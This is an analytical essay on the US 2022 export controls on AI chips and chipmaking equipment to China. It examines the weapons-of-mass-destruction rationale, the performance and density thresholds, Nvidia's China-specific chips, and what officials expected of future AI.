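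The added value of a country-wide rule over a list of restricted buyers depends more on expectations about AI. A smuggler can move enough chips for a typical PLA order in a few crates under either system. A country-wide ban is much better at preventing purchases of many thousands of chips, and the buyers at that scale are mostly civilian technology companies. If their models remain only modestly useful to the army, most of the ban's additional effect is a burden on civilians. Keeping chips from those companies may be the ban's main military benefit if the models become very powerful, because military-civil fusion could give the army access to them.

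Allen described the chip ban as an attempt to "strangle" China's AI industry, a much broader aim than keeping chips from the PLA. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated a narrower aim in the preamble, which was to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests.

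## Chipmaking equipment and its link to weapons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted chipmaking equipment, to keep Chinese factories from making the chips that China could no longer buy. Of the items covered by the rule, this equipment has the least direct link to weapons, because it is used to make chips rather than to simulate warheads or jam radar. BIS explained the link in the rule's preamble. Advanced tools let a factory make advanced chips, which run faster, use power more efficiently and store more data. Computers built from such chips can handle the "data volumes and computational loads" of modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles. BIS concluded that China's ability to make these chips at home would harm US security.

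### Which factories the rule covers

BIS treated a Chinese factory as advanced if it made any of the following:

- Logic chips with non-planar transistors, or chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. A transistor is a switch in which a "gate" controls the current through a channel. In a planar transistor the channel lies flat under the gate. Very small planar transistors leak current even when they are off, so manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. Some companies call the generation in which most of them did this "16 nanometres" and others "14". The number is a label and no longer measures any part of the transistor.
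- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. DRAM is a computer's working memory. The pitch is the distance from one line of a repeating pattern to the next, so at this threshold the lines repeat every 36 nanometres.
- NAND memory with 128 layers or more. NAND is the storage in phones and solid-state drives, and it keeps data when the power is off. Manufacturers fit more of it on a chip by stacking the memory cells in layers.

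Some of these definitions were loose. A year later, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with public commenters that "technology node", the industry's term for a generation, had no consistent technical meaning, and that it had not explained how to measure half-pitch. It then defined both.

Once a factory makes one of these chips, the licence requirement covers supplies for every chip made there, including old types. An exporter who doesn't know what a Chinese factory makes also needs a licence to send it chipmaking tools, materials, software or technology. The machines that BIS added to the control list need a licence whoever in China buys them. Most of these machines deposit the extremely thin metal films inside advanced chips.

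The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set no such thresholds for supplies to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. In principle, the 2022 rule covered American screws and tubing for a new Chinese machine, even one that would make only older types of chip. BIS admitted in 2023 that this was too broad and limited the rule to goods on the Commerce Control List, but refused to exempt equipment for older chips. Many tools work for both old and new generations, and officials feared that a Chinese toolmaking industry would undermine all the other controls. This adds a step to the argument linking the controls to weapons, since the American part goes into a Chinese tool before any chip is made.

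### Why BIS needed weapons of mass destruction

BIS could restrict machines without mentioning WMD. It controlled the newly listed tools for "regional stability", a much broader ground that it also used for advanced chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a toolmaker could at the time legally sell a Chinese factory a machine made outside the United States, as long as no American helped make, sell, install or service it. Keeping Americans out of such work was harder than restricting machines, because BIS had to use its power over "US persons", which Congress had tied to WMD, missiles and military intelligence.

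That power normally depends on what a person knows, but BIS can also inform Americans that an activity "could involve" support for a forbidden purpose, after which they need a licence for it. In October 2022 it used this procedure to notify every American at once through the Federal Register, much as it had notified Nvidia by letter. An engineer therefore needs a licence to repair a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese factory even if, as far as she can tell, the factory makes only phone chips.

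The argument that a chip from an advanced factory could end up in a weapons laboratory's computer meets the legal test, but it doesn't show that the risk was large. The standard is low, since a server rack or a cooling pump could end up there too.

The restriction affected foreign companies too. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, published soon after the rule, reported that ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography machines, had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. At least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip companies were US citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

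One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that allied governments have had similar powers for decades to stop their citizens from helping weapons programmes. None had told its citizens that helping to make advanced chips in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. In its reply, BIS exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, but didn't defend the connection between chipmaking and these weapons. An American doing the same job for a Chinese chipmaker still needs a licence. BIS may trust allied companies and their governments to be careful, but the exemption fits a worry about Chinese companies gaining expertise better than a worry about where particular chips go.

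### The example of gate-all-around transistors

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrated its argument with the gate-all-around transistor, the successor to the fin design. The gate completely surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage further and lets manufacturers continue to the 3-nanometre generation and below. In the October preamble, BIS cited its own August 2022 rule for the claim that such chips run 50 percent faster than "bulk" technologies. It added that they resist radiation and that faster chips are critical for modelling nuclear explosions and missiles.

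The August rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), restricts software for designing gate-all-around chips, a control that the United States had agreed with other governments the previous December. BIS wrote that better chips would advance many commercial and military applications, and its only examples were defence and communications satellites. Radiation resistance, which is very useful in a satellite, hardly matters in a supercomputer on the ground. BIS added nuclear and missile simulation to its rationale in October, when it needed a connection with weapons of mass destruction to restrict what Americans could do.

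The added claim is true, but the benefit is modest. Finer simulations need much more computation, so a computer that is 50 percent faster lets physicists make the cells of a three-dimensional model only about 10 percent narrower. A new generation of chips also fits more transistors on each chip and uses less electricity per calculation. But the example concerns 3-nanometre chips, and BIS set its threshold several generations earlier, at 16/14 nanometres.

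China had also shown that it could build a very powerful computer with chips below that threshold. In 2016 the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi introduced Sunway TaihuLight, with a theoretical peak of about 125 petaflops in double precision. Its processors were Chinese and reportedly from the 28-nanometre generation. Newer chips would have made the machine smaller and cheaper to run, which would help a weapons laboratory but isn't essential to its work.

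### Older chips and phone memory

Most chips in weapons are not advanced. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* notes that many weapons systems use older generations of chips, which also account for a large share of the chips in cars and consumer electronics. Gregory Allen explained in his October 2022 analysis for CSIS that manufacturers throughout aerospace don't like to change the design of a safety-critical system once it has passed long tests. A new missile can therefore contain much older chips than a new phone.

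The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had conceded part of this objection, while maintaining that hypersonic missiles and weapons-design computers do need advanced chips. In 2023 it also wrote that "future advanced weapon systems" would need advanced logic chips and memory that could store large amounts of data quickly, and that advanced memory would let new military platforms use autonomy and data analysis. This is a reasonable answer, but it moves the argument from China's existing nuclear and missile programmes to a forecast about future weapons, some of which would use AI. The forecast is modest, since each generation of weapons has used more computing than the last.

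The memory thresholds are harder to defend. When the rule came out, Apple was considering memory from YMTC, a Chinese manufacturer, for iPhones sold in China, and the rule threatened YMTC's most advanced factories. A commenter told BIS there was no security reason to restrict factories that make NAND memory because it is so widely available. BIS replied that it had chosen 128 layers to separate memory that anyone can buy from the kinds that raise security concerns. But the American company Micron had been selling 176-layer memory since 2020, and the October rule still let most Chinese buyers purchase it.

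BIS also restricted Chinese production of logic chips more tightly than Chinese purchases of them. A Chinese phone maker could still buy 4-nanometre processors from the American company Qualcomm, while an American engineer needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make 14-nanometre ones.

The military rationale for the equipment controls is good for logic chips. A production line that makes phone processors can switch to supercomputer processors, which the listed supercomputing centres could no longer order from Taiwan. An advanced factory in China would let them escape the chip controls. The rationale is much weaker for NAND, because Chinese buyers could get plenty of it without a domestic factory.

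One commenter thought the controls were too weak because a Chinese factory could buy a production line and resell it to a company that makes military products. BIS answered that such a transfer already needs its permission and that toolmakers usually keep staff on site. However, foreign suppliers had begun to withdraw staff from Chinese factories after the October rule, so in some places fewer of them were there to notice a transfer.

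### Pushing Chinese chipmaking backwards

Allen, writing for CSIS, saw a more ambitious aim in the equipment controls: the government was trying to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level". SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, already produced 14-nanometre chips, and YMTC produced memory at the 128-layer threshold. Advanced factories depend on their suppliers for spare parts, repairs and advice, and might have to slow down or stop if American companies cut these off. Allen concluded that the government wanted to put SMIC's 14-nanometre line and YMTC's best factories out of business.

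Officials described a narrower aim. Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the rule was meant "to prevent China from getting to the next step", according to *A Seismic Shift*. The rule's terms support Allen's reading, because BIS set the thresholds at levels Chinese factories had already reached and restricted even the servicing of machines they owned. If BIS had wanted only to stop the next step, it could have let existing lines continue. Officials may have seen no practical way to supply an existing line without also helping the factory improve it. Either way, the effect on existing production fits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead better than it fits the argument about WMD.

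In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, at least one full generation beyond the threshold, which showed that SMIC's production had not regressed. CSIS explains in *Where the Chips Fall* that SMIC had used older lithography machines and split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. A commenter had warned BIS about this method when explaining why "technology node" was a poor standard. Chinese companies had also stockpiled equipment, as Allen noted at the time. SMIC got around the distinction between advanced and older factories by joining one of each with a bridge and an automated track that carried wafers between them, so the two worked as a single plant. BIS didn't address such connections until 2024.

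### Controls that take years to work

Equipment controls take effect more slowly than a ban on chip sales, which affects buyers as soon as their stocks run low. A factory can keep using the machines it has, so the main loss is in the factories that China can't build or improve later. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, defended this approach in a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He said that if the United States keeps the controls in place, "the gains will compound over time".

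Estimates of how much time the United States would gain varied widely. Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, expected the controls to slow China by two to five years. Peter Wennink, then the chief executive of ASML, had said in 2021 that export controls would drive China to build its own industry and that China could do everything itself within 15 years. ASML had sales to lose, but the drawback he described is real. The controls delay China only temporarily, and the United States may then face a competitor that no longer needs foreign machines.

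Anyone who accepts that bargain must think that computing will be valuable during the delay, though not necessarily because of AI. BIS mentioned China's goal of having forces by 2027 that could deter the United States from intervening in a Taiwan crisis. An official who feared a war in the late 2020s could value a few years' delay for that reason alone, although chips that China failed to make in 2025 would have had little effect on weapons in service by 2027. Someone who saw computing as a general source of economic and military strength would also want the delay.

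The bargain is more attractive to someone who expects transformative AI to arrive before China can replace the foreign tools, because a few years' delay could then matter more than the Chinese industry that follows it. If the value of computing grows slowly for decades, Wennink's objection is much stronger. Officials didn't set out this reasoning in the rule. Powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that supply data very quickly. The DRAM threshold made it harder for China to produce such memory, but BIS let Chinese companies keep buying it until 2024, which suggests that officials didn't design the equipment and memory controls mainly around AI.

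By 2025 the equipment controls appeared to be limiting how many AI chips China could make. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Chinese production was probably stuck at 7 nanometres. He cited a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make only 200,000 that year. He also cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Nvidia expected to make 5 million in 2025, each perhaps five or six times as powerful as Huawei's. On these figures, Nvidia was producing roughly 80 to 150 times as much computing power as Huawei. McGuire helped run the policy he was defending, and he acknowledged that other estimates of Huawei's output ran into the millions. Nvidia also sells to the whole world, so the gap between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between the two companies. Some of the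 shortfall comes from an older restriction that keeps China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

The shortage matters far less to a weapons laboratory than to an AI company. McGuire said that China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. Frontier, the first American exascale supercomputer, has about 38,000 graphics processors. Those processors are much larger than phone chips and harder to make without defects, but a country with that much advanced production can supply a few such machines if it prioritizes them. The equipment controls have therefore done little to keep China from making chips for nuclear and missile simulation, the use that BIS stressed in its legal argument. They have done more to limit computing on the scale that leading AI companies want. This outcome makes the equipment controls easier to justify by the future value of computing than by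 the needs of weapons designers, though it can't prove what officials intended in 2022.

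## What the performance thresholds show about the controls' target

The performance thresholds in the chip control are better evidence of what officials wanted than its later effects are, because officials chose the thresholds in advance. They are also better evidence than a preamble, which can list any number of purposes, because the drafters had to decide which properties of a chip worried them before they could set a threshold for requiring a licence.

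### The two conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security put a chip in classification 3A090 if it meets both of these conditions:

- Links. The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding up both directions and all its connections except those to working memory.
- Processing. The number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, is 4,800 or more.

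Multiplying by bit length makes different number formats comparable. Many chips can do twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a score of 4,992. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters use the manufacturer's figures but leave out any gain from skipping zeros, a shortcut that can double the advertised speed of an AI chip.

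The table applies the conditions to four chips. The figures for the A100 come from its data sheet (NVIDIA 2021), and those for the H100 and MI250X come from NVIDIA's and AMD's product pages. The A800 is a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China.

| Chip | Links (GB/s) | Score at 16 bits | Score in double precision | Licence needed under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 19.5 × 64 = 1,248 | Yes |
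| H100 | 900 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 67 × 64 = 4,288 | Yes |
| MI250X | 800 | 383 × 16 = 6,128 | 95.7 × 64 = 6,125 | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 19.5 × 64 = 1,248 | No |

The A100 exceeds the processing threshold by 4 percent and meets the link threshold exactly. BIS had already used that chip as the standard in its August letter to Nvidia, and evidently set the thresholds to fit it. The thresholds show no sign that BIS worked out how much computing a dangerous use requires.

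If BIS had counted only double-precision (64-bit) operations, both of Nvidia's chips would have fallen below the threshold. A chip needs 75 trillion such operations a second to score 4,800, almost four times the A100's rate. Officials who cared only about simulating warheads and missiles would have had good reason to set a separate, much lower threshold for double precision. In her briefing, Kendler gave the chip threshold as 300 trillion operations "at 16 bits", the format used for AI training, and the supercomputer threshold as 100 petaflops "at 64 bits".

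The MI250X complicates this, because its 64-bit or 16-bit performance alone is enough to require a licence. An AMD data sheet charts its 64-bit performance under high-performance computing and its 16-bit performance under AI, and the chip powers the Frontier supercomputer. The processing condition therefore also covers some chips used for simulation, but only very fast ones.

### How many A100s make a supercomputer

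Reaching BIS's supercomputer threshold of 100 petaflops in double precision takes 5,129 A100s, each performing 19.5 trillion operations per second. The same threshold takes 1,493 H100s or 1,045 MI250Xs. The A100's speed here depends on its special circuits for multiplying matrices, which not all simulation software can use. Without them, each chip performs 9.7 trillion operations per second, and reaching the threshold takes 10,310 A100s.

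BIS's example of the volume limit is a room with 400 racks. Chips like the A100 usually come eight to a server, so 5,129 of them would need 642 servers, which would fit easily in that room. The same machine could train GPT-3 in about a week if each A100 sustained 100 trillion operations a second. The original training run took about 314 billion trillion operations.

The chip control helps restrict supercomputers even though a single A100 provides only a five-thousandth of the capacity in that definition. The supercomputer control applies only when the seller knows where the goods are going, and a buyer could collect chips from many sellers. One commenter also warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the operator of a smaller machine could quietly upgrade it past the threshold after the sale. Restricting each chip makes both kinds of evasion harder, so the weapons-design rationale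 supports some control on individual chips, but it doesn't explain why BIS tailored that control to 16-bit performance.

### Why the links matter

Training GPT-3 on a single A100 would take about a century, so developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips.

GPT-3 has to be split across several chips because it would fill the memory of more than four A100s. Each chip in a server can hold a slice of every layer and calculate its part of the layer's output. The chips then have to combine their parts before any can start on the next layer, and they do this many times for each batch of text.

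Developers also divide the text among groups of servers. Each group calculates adjustments to the model from its own passages, and the groups then average their adjustments so that every copy stays the same. If the connections are slow, even fast chips are idle much of the time during this process.

The A100's 600-gigabyte links mainly serve the first kind of division. They join up to 16 chips, and NVIDIA (2020) advertises a server connected in this way as "a single gigantic GPU". Data usually travels between servers over a separate network at less than a tenth of that speed. The link threshold is therefore a marker of chips intended for data centres, not a measure of how well a chip works with thousands of others. Companies rarely pay for such links on chips they intend for other uses.

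In his October 2022 analysis for CSIS, Gregory Allen took this condition to mean that officials wanted to restrict chips for the data centres and supercomputing facilities that train and run large AI models, while letting China buy powerful chips for individual computers, such as game consoles. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video-game card that went on sale that month, scored about 5,285, more than the A100, but it had no fast links and needed no licence.

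Simulations also use the links between chips. In some, each chip handles a block of cells, and neighbouring blocks exchange the values along their borders after every time step. A block with 1,000 cells along each edge contains a billion cells, of which about six million, or 0.6 percent, lie on its faces. The chips therefore send little data compared with what they calculate, but they send it very often, so short delays may matter more than a high transfer rate. Other simulations require every chip to exchange data with every other. One common method that requires this is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a quantity that varies in space into waves. Nvidia uses it to advertise the H100's performance in linked systems.

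The A100 was also a better simulation chip than its predecessor, the V100. In slides hosted by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a US government supercomputing centre, it runs nine scientific programs, including NASA's aerodynamics program FUN3D, 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast. But its ordinary double-precision speed rose by only about a quarter, from 7.8 to 9.7 trillion operations a second, while its link speed doubled and its 16-bit speed rose to two and a half times the V100's. BIS chose the two measures on which the A100 differed most from the V100, which China could go on buying.

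### The A800 and performance density

A chip needs a licence only if it meets the thresholds for both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia could slow the A100's links and still sell it in China with its full processing power. A month after the rule, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese server makers were already advertising this slower version, the A800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said that production had begun in the third quarter and that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, said the slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together.

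The downgrade from the A100 to the A800 was modest. Data takes one and a half times as long to cross the A800's slower links, so even a job that consisted entirely of exchanges over those links would take only 50 percent longer. If such exchanges took up a fifth of the training time on A100s, the same job would take 10 percent longer on A800s, and a buyer could make up for that with somewhat more chips. The A800 was as good as the A100 for work that fits on one chip.

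Nvidia then did the same with the H100. Fortune (2023) describes the resulting H800 as another chip tailor-made for China with links below the threshold. The H800's 16-bit score was more than three times the processing threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links didn't prevent a Chinese company from training a large model.

In October 2023 BIS removed the link condition from 3A090, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. (BIS said in one reply to public comments that it had kept the link measure, but the new 3A090 has none.) It also introduced performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scored at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. BIS had fitted this threshold, like the old one, to the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres and so a density of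 about 6.0.

Density matters because a designer can split a large chip into small ones. If a company divided the A100 into three equal parts, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could combine them to recover most of the original performance. But each part would have the same density as the whole, so it would still need a licence.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Ben Buchanan said that he and his colleagues would have used the 2023 density parameter in 2022 if they were doing it again. Buchanan worked on the controls in the Biden White House and later served there as a special adviser on AI. By the time of the interview he knew about the A800, and he didn't say that anyone had proposed the parameter in 2022. Still, his regret suggests that officials were more worried about computing power than about the speed of the links. They seem to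 have used the link condition to identify the chips they wanted to restrict, but it let too much computing power through.

### Which purpose each threshold fits

Kendler's answer at the October briefing, that the controls are "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence", accurately describes the legal test. An exporter can look up a chip's speed in a data sheet, but can't be expected to decide what counts as AI or what a customer will do with the chip. A rule can still target AI without defining it, just as a limit on engine size can target racing cars.

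The technical notes to 3A090 reveal more about the controls' target than Kendler's answer does. They extend the processing condition to "primitive computational units", which may contain "modifiable weights". Weights are most of an AI model's parameters. The examples include artificial neurons, "spiking units" that imitate the way nerve cells fire, and units that calculate with light. A list of covered chips includes neural, vision and text processors. Some of the examples also have uses outside AI, but the usual methods of solving the equations for an exploding warhead don't require artificial neurons. The drafters were clearly thinking about AI hardware, including kinds that hardly anyone sold yet.

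The processing threshold therefore fits AI best. The link threshold fits large computing facilities, whether they train AI models or run simulations, though it fits training slightly better because of how the two kinds of work use links. Together they describe a chip for training and running large AI models in a data centre. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (December 2022) reached a similar conclusion, attributing the chip ban to the role of such chips in deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

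The supercomputer threshold is the one that fits the weapons-design rationale, because it counts double-precision operations. Kendler described it as covering "exascale supercomputers", although its 100 petaflops is a tenth of exascale in double precision. Her description would be correct for AI arithmetic, since the 5,129 A100s needed to reach the threshold perform 1.6 billion billion 16-bit operations a second. She may have been speaking loosely.

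The thresholds fit surveillance and electronic warfare worst. Developers often need only one or a few powerful chips to train models for these uses, and the October 2022 rule let them buy such chips freely if the links between chips were slow. If officials had mainly wanted to keep AI out of Chinese jammers and police cameras, they would have had little reason to include a condition on link speed.

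In the 2022 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned AI and weapons design side by side without explaining how one would help the other. In the 2023 revision, BIS wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. By that reasoning, a threshold for AI training can serve even the nuclear rationale.

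### A threshold that stays still

BIS fixed the thresholds at 4,800 and 600, with no provision for raising them as chips improve. If the best chips start at the threshold and double in performance every *d* years, then after *t* years they are 2^(*t*/*d*) times as fast as a chip at the threshold. For comparison, the table's last column shows the older sliding scale, which keeps the gap at two generations, or a factor of four.

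| Years after the rule | Fixed threshold, doubling every two years | Fixed threshold, doubling every three years | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

After ten years the gap would be 32-fold if scores doubled every two years and 10-fold if they doubled every three. Doubling every two years is a cautious assumption, because the V100 of 2017 scored about 2,000 and the H100 of 2022 almost eight times as much, a doubling roughly every 20 months.

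In this example, the fixed threshold is more lenient toward China than the sliding scale for the first four to six years and much stricter after that. Most of its benefit to the United States comes in the later years, so it appeals most to people who think denying China computing will still be worthwhile in the 2030s.

The table compares single chips, but the rule put no limit on how many weaker chips a Chinese company could buy. With a gap of eight, the company can still do the same work, but it needs eight times as many chips, with the extra cost and electricity. The comparison also depends on the threshold limiting processing power. The threshold often didn't do so until BIS removed the link condition, because a company like Nvidia could raise a chip's processing score without limit as long as it kept the links slow.

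Allen wrote that the administration intended to keep the thresholds fixed, so that China would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced. He gave no source for this, and the rule contains no such promise. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would keep reviewing its controls, including numerical parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated". Its first major change to the chip thresholds made them stricter, and the 2026 policy on the H200 allows sales of chips far above them.

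The choice was still a departure from earlier practice. BIS already controlled powerful computers based on the combined performance of their chips, and a commenter noted that the limit was about to rise from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops". That increase followed the sliding scale, but BIS did not announce a similar plan for 3A090, which fits Kendler's statement that the rule was meant to preserve the largest possible lead.

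A fixed threshold also covers more products over time. Kendler said that BIS designed the measures to cover only the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today", and Allen noted that the benchmarks covered a relatively small part of demand in 2022. But the RTX 4090, a gaming card, had already passed the processing threshold, and later gaming cards and office computers would pass it too. If officials never raised the threshold, a narrow control on data-centre chips would eventually restrict many ordinary products.

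### What the numbers imply about AI's future

A widening gap matters much more for some uses than for others. A police camera that already recognises faces gains little from a faster chip, and a single weapons simulation gains only a little detail. Large AI models, however, had kept improving as developers used more computing, so an official who expected that to continue had a good reason to leave the threshold where it was. Officials could also have chosen a fixed number because it is simple to write and they can always change it later.

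Allen went further, concluding that the policy signals that the administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". The thresholds support a weaker conclusion, that officials wanted to limit large-scale AI computing and expected it to stay valuable. No number in 3A090 corresponds to a level of AI ability. Officials could have chosen these thresholds whether they expected AGI within ten years or only better translation, image analysis and military planning software.

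The rule also did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips over the internet from data centres abroad, possibly even in the United States, as a commenter pointed out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. The omission did little harm to the weapons-design rationale, because a weapons laboratory would hardly run secret warhead calculations on a foreign company's computers. It mattered much more for AI companies, which could train a model abroad and bring home a copy. BIS may have lacked the legal power or the time to deal with rented computing in 2022, but the gap is difficult to reconcile with a rule designed above all to keep China from training the most capable models.

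## What officials expected of future AI

In October 2022, officials published no forecast of what AI would be able to do. The performance thresholds show that they wanted to limit large-scale AI computing, but not how powerful they thought AI would become. Better evidence comes from their public statements that autumn, what the policy's designers wrote before joining the government, and what they have said since.

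### The public record of 2022

Officials explained the policy in six main public statements between mid-September and early November. These are the remarks in each that come closest to a forecast about AI:

- 16 September: Sullivan said that computing technologies, including AI, would be particularly important "over the coming decade".
- 30 September: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council mentioned large language models among his concerns about advanced chips.
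- 7 October, press release: the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted Kendler as saying that China "seeks to become a world leader" in AI by 2030.
- 7 October, preamble to the rule: the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China had announced its intent to become "the world leader in AI by 2030".
- 13 October: Kendler quoted the National Security Commission on AI, which had called AI technologies "the most powerful tools in generations", but she looked no further ahead.
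- 2 November: Kendler told a technical advisory committee that AI and advanced computing were "crucial" to China's military modernization goals. If China reached those goals, she said, it would be much better able to project power abroad.

No official mentioned AGI, superintelligence or scaling laws in these statements, or estimated when AI might reach a given level of ability. The only date they attached to AI was China's own target of 2030. BIS wrote in the preamble that chips had "helped to transform the world", but it was describing commercial uses such as communications and health care. Kendler's November remark was a prediction, but it concerned the reach of China's armed forces.

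Chhabra's remark is the most interesting of the six because he made it two months before ChatGPT came out. The moderator had asked whether the letters to Nvidia were a sign of wider restrictions to come. According to the Brookings transcript, Chhabra said the government was concerned about how some countries might use these chips for modelling, weapons development and large language models. He added that the restrictions took account of how fast a chip works with "a large number of other chips". So at least one senior official already connected the policy with language models. He didn't say what he feared such models would do, and GPT-3 could already write propaganda, which would have been enough to prompt the comment.

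The rule quoted the intelligence agencies' published prediction that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, so BIS was willing to include a forecast. It may have had no comparable government estimate to quote for AI.

Gregory Allen's inference that the administration believed the hype about transformative AI also dates from October 2022. In his analysis for CSIS, he imagined Washington telling Beijing that AI was the future and that China couldn't come along. Allen wrote this before ChatGPT was released, so later events can't have influenced it. But he had known Ben Buchanan, one of the policy's designers, since about 2016, and may already have had some idea of what Buchanan believed when he read the rule. He also didn't say whether "transformative" meant as important as electricity or something much more sudden.

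### A change of language in 2023

On a call with reporters on 16 October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the updated rules were "specifically designed to control access to computing power" and would "significantly slow" China's development of "next generation frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. No official had described the controls this way in 2022. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*, which reported the call, BIS now also required exporters to notify it about certain weaker chips because a buyer with enough money could, in the bureau's words, use them "to train large-scale AI systems". The bureau also asked cloud companies how they would find out whether a customer was working on a "dual-use AI foundation model", a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

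BIS was still acting under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the need to fit a regulation to that law can't fully explain why officials didn't mention frontier AI in 2022, particularly in speeches and briefings, where they could speak more freely. Some of the change was probably just in vocabulary, because few people used "frontier" in this sense before 2023. ChatGPT had also made language models familiar, whereas a cabinet secretary who cited their future to justify a trade restriction in 2022 would have had to explain what they were. Officials may have come to expect more from AI too.

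The formal justification changed less than Raimondo's language did. BIS still linked advanced AI to military uses such as planning, radar and jamming. In November 2023 Kendler called the new rules "consistent with last year's" and said they responded to China's use of American technology in military modernization, according to WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*. She then said they restricted items used to develop advanced AI. She evidently saw no conflict between the two descriptions, and an official in 2022 might not have either.

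### What the designers had already written

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. Besides himself and Chhabra, he named Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. People often remember having been right all along, so what members of this group published before 2021 is a useful check on his account.

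In August 2020, when Buchanan was an academic at Georgetown University, he published "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" in Foreign Affairs. By his own summary, he urged policymakers to focus on computing power instead of data. Many people at the time called data "the new oil", which suggested that China would do well in AI because it had a huge population and weak privacy protections. If computing power mattered more, the advantage lay with the United States and its allies, which controlled the supply of advanced chips. Buchanan, who later helped design the chip controls, had therefore published their central idea two years before BIS issued them.

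He says that two developments in 2020 convinced him of this. The first was OpenAI's scaling-laws paper, some of whose authors later founded the AI company Anthropic. The researchers found that with the best use of computing power *C*, a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. This gain is modest, but it was remarkably regular over a more than millionfold range of computing power.

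The second was GPT-3, released that May, which showed that larger models could do new things. In OpenAI's tests, a version with 13 billion parameters got about half of a set of two-digit additions right after seeing a few examples. The full version, with 175 billion parameters, got all of them right. Researchers could predict from the scaling law that loss would fall, but not which skills would appear or when. A reader in 2020 could reasonably conclude that more computing power would keep producing better models, but the measurements didn't show whether this would lead to AGI.

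In 2020 Khan and Alexander Mann published *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* at CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Buchanan also worked. They argued that specialised chips can be up to thousands of times as efficient as ordinary processors for AI, and that a developer using older AI chips would face costs at least ten times as high as one using the best. This cost argument applies to any AI system that needs a lot of computing, whether it sorts satellite photographs or approaches human intelligence.

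In another paper from that year, Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny China chipmaking equipment so that it would have to keep importing advanced chips from democracies. The October 2022 rule followed this plan for equipment but also barred China from importing the most powerful chips. The earlier plan would have kept China dependent on imports, with the option of cutting it off later. Officials chose not to wait, possibly in part because they believed AI was advancing quickly.

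The National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report Kendler quoted, wrote that AI with more general abilities could bring leaps in capability, along with new risks, and advised the government to monitor progress. The commission treated this as a possibility to prepare for, and its proposals on chips aimed only at a two-generation lead. Kendler did not quote the passage on general AI in her briefing.

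### What Buchanan and McGuire say they believed

In December 2024, when Buchanan was still the White House special adviser on AI, Allen asked him whether large general-purpose models had been on his mind in 2022. Allen first observed that a government must cite the reasons its legal powers require, but needn't list every reason that was "in your mind" (CSIS transcript, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

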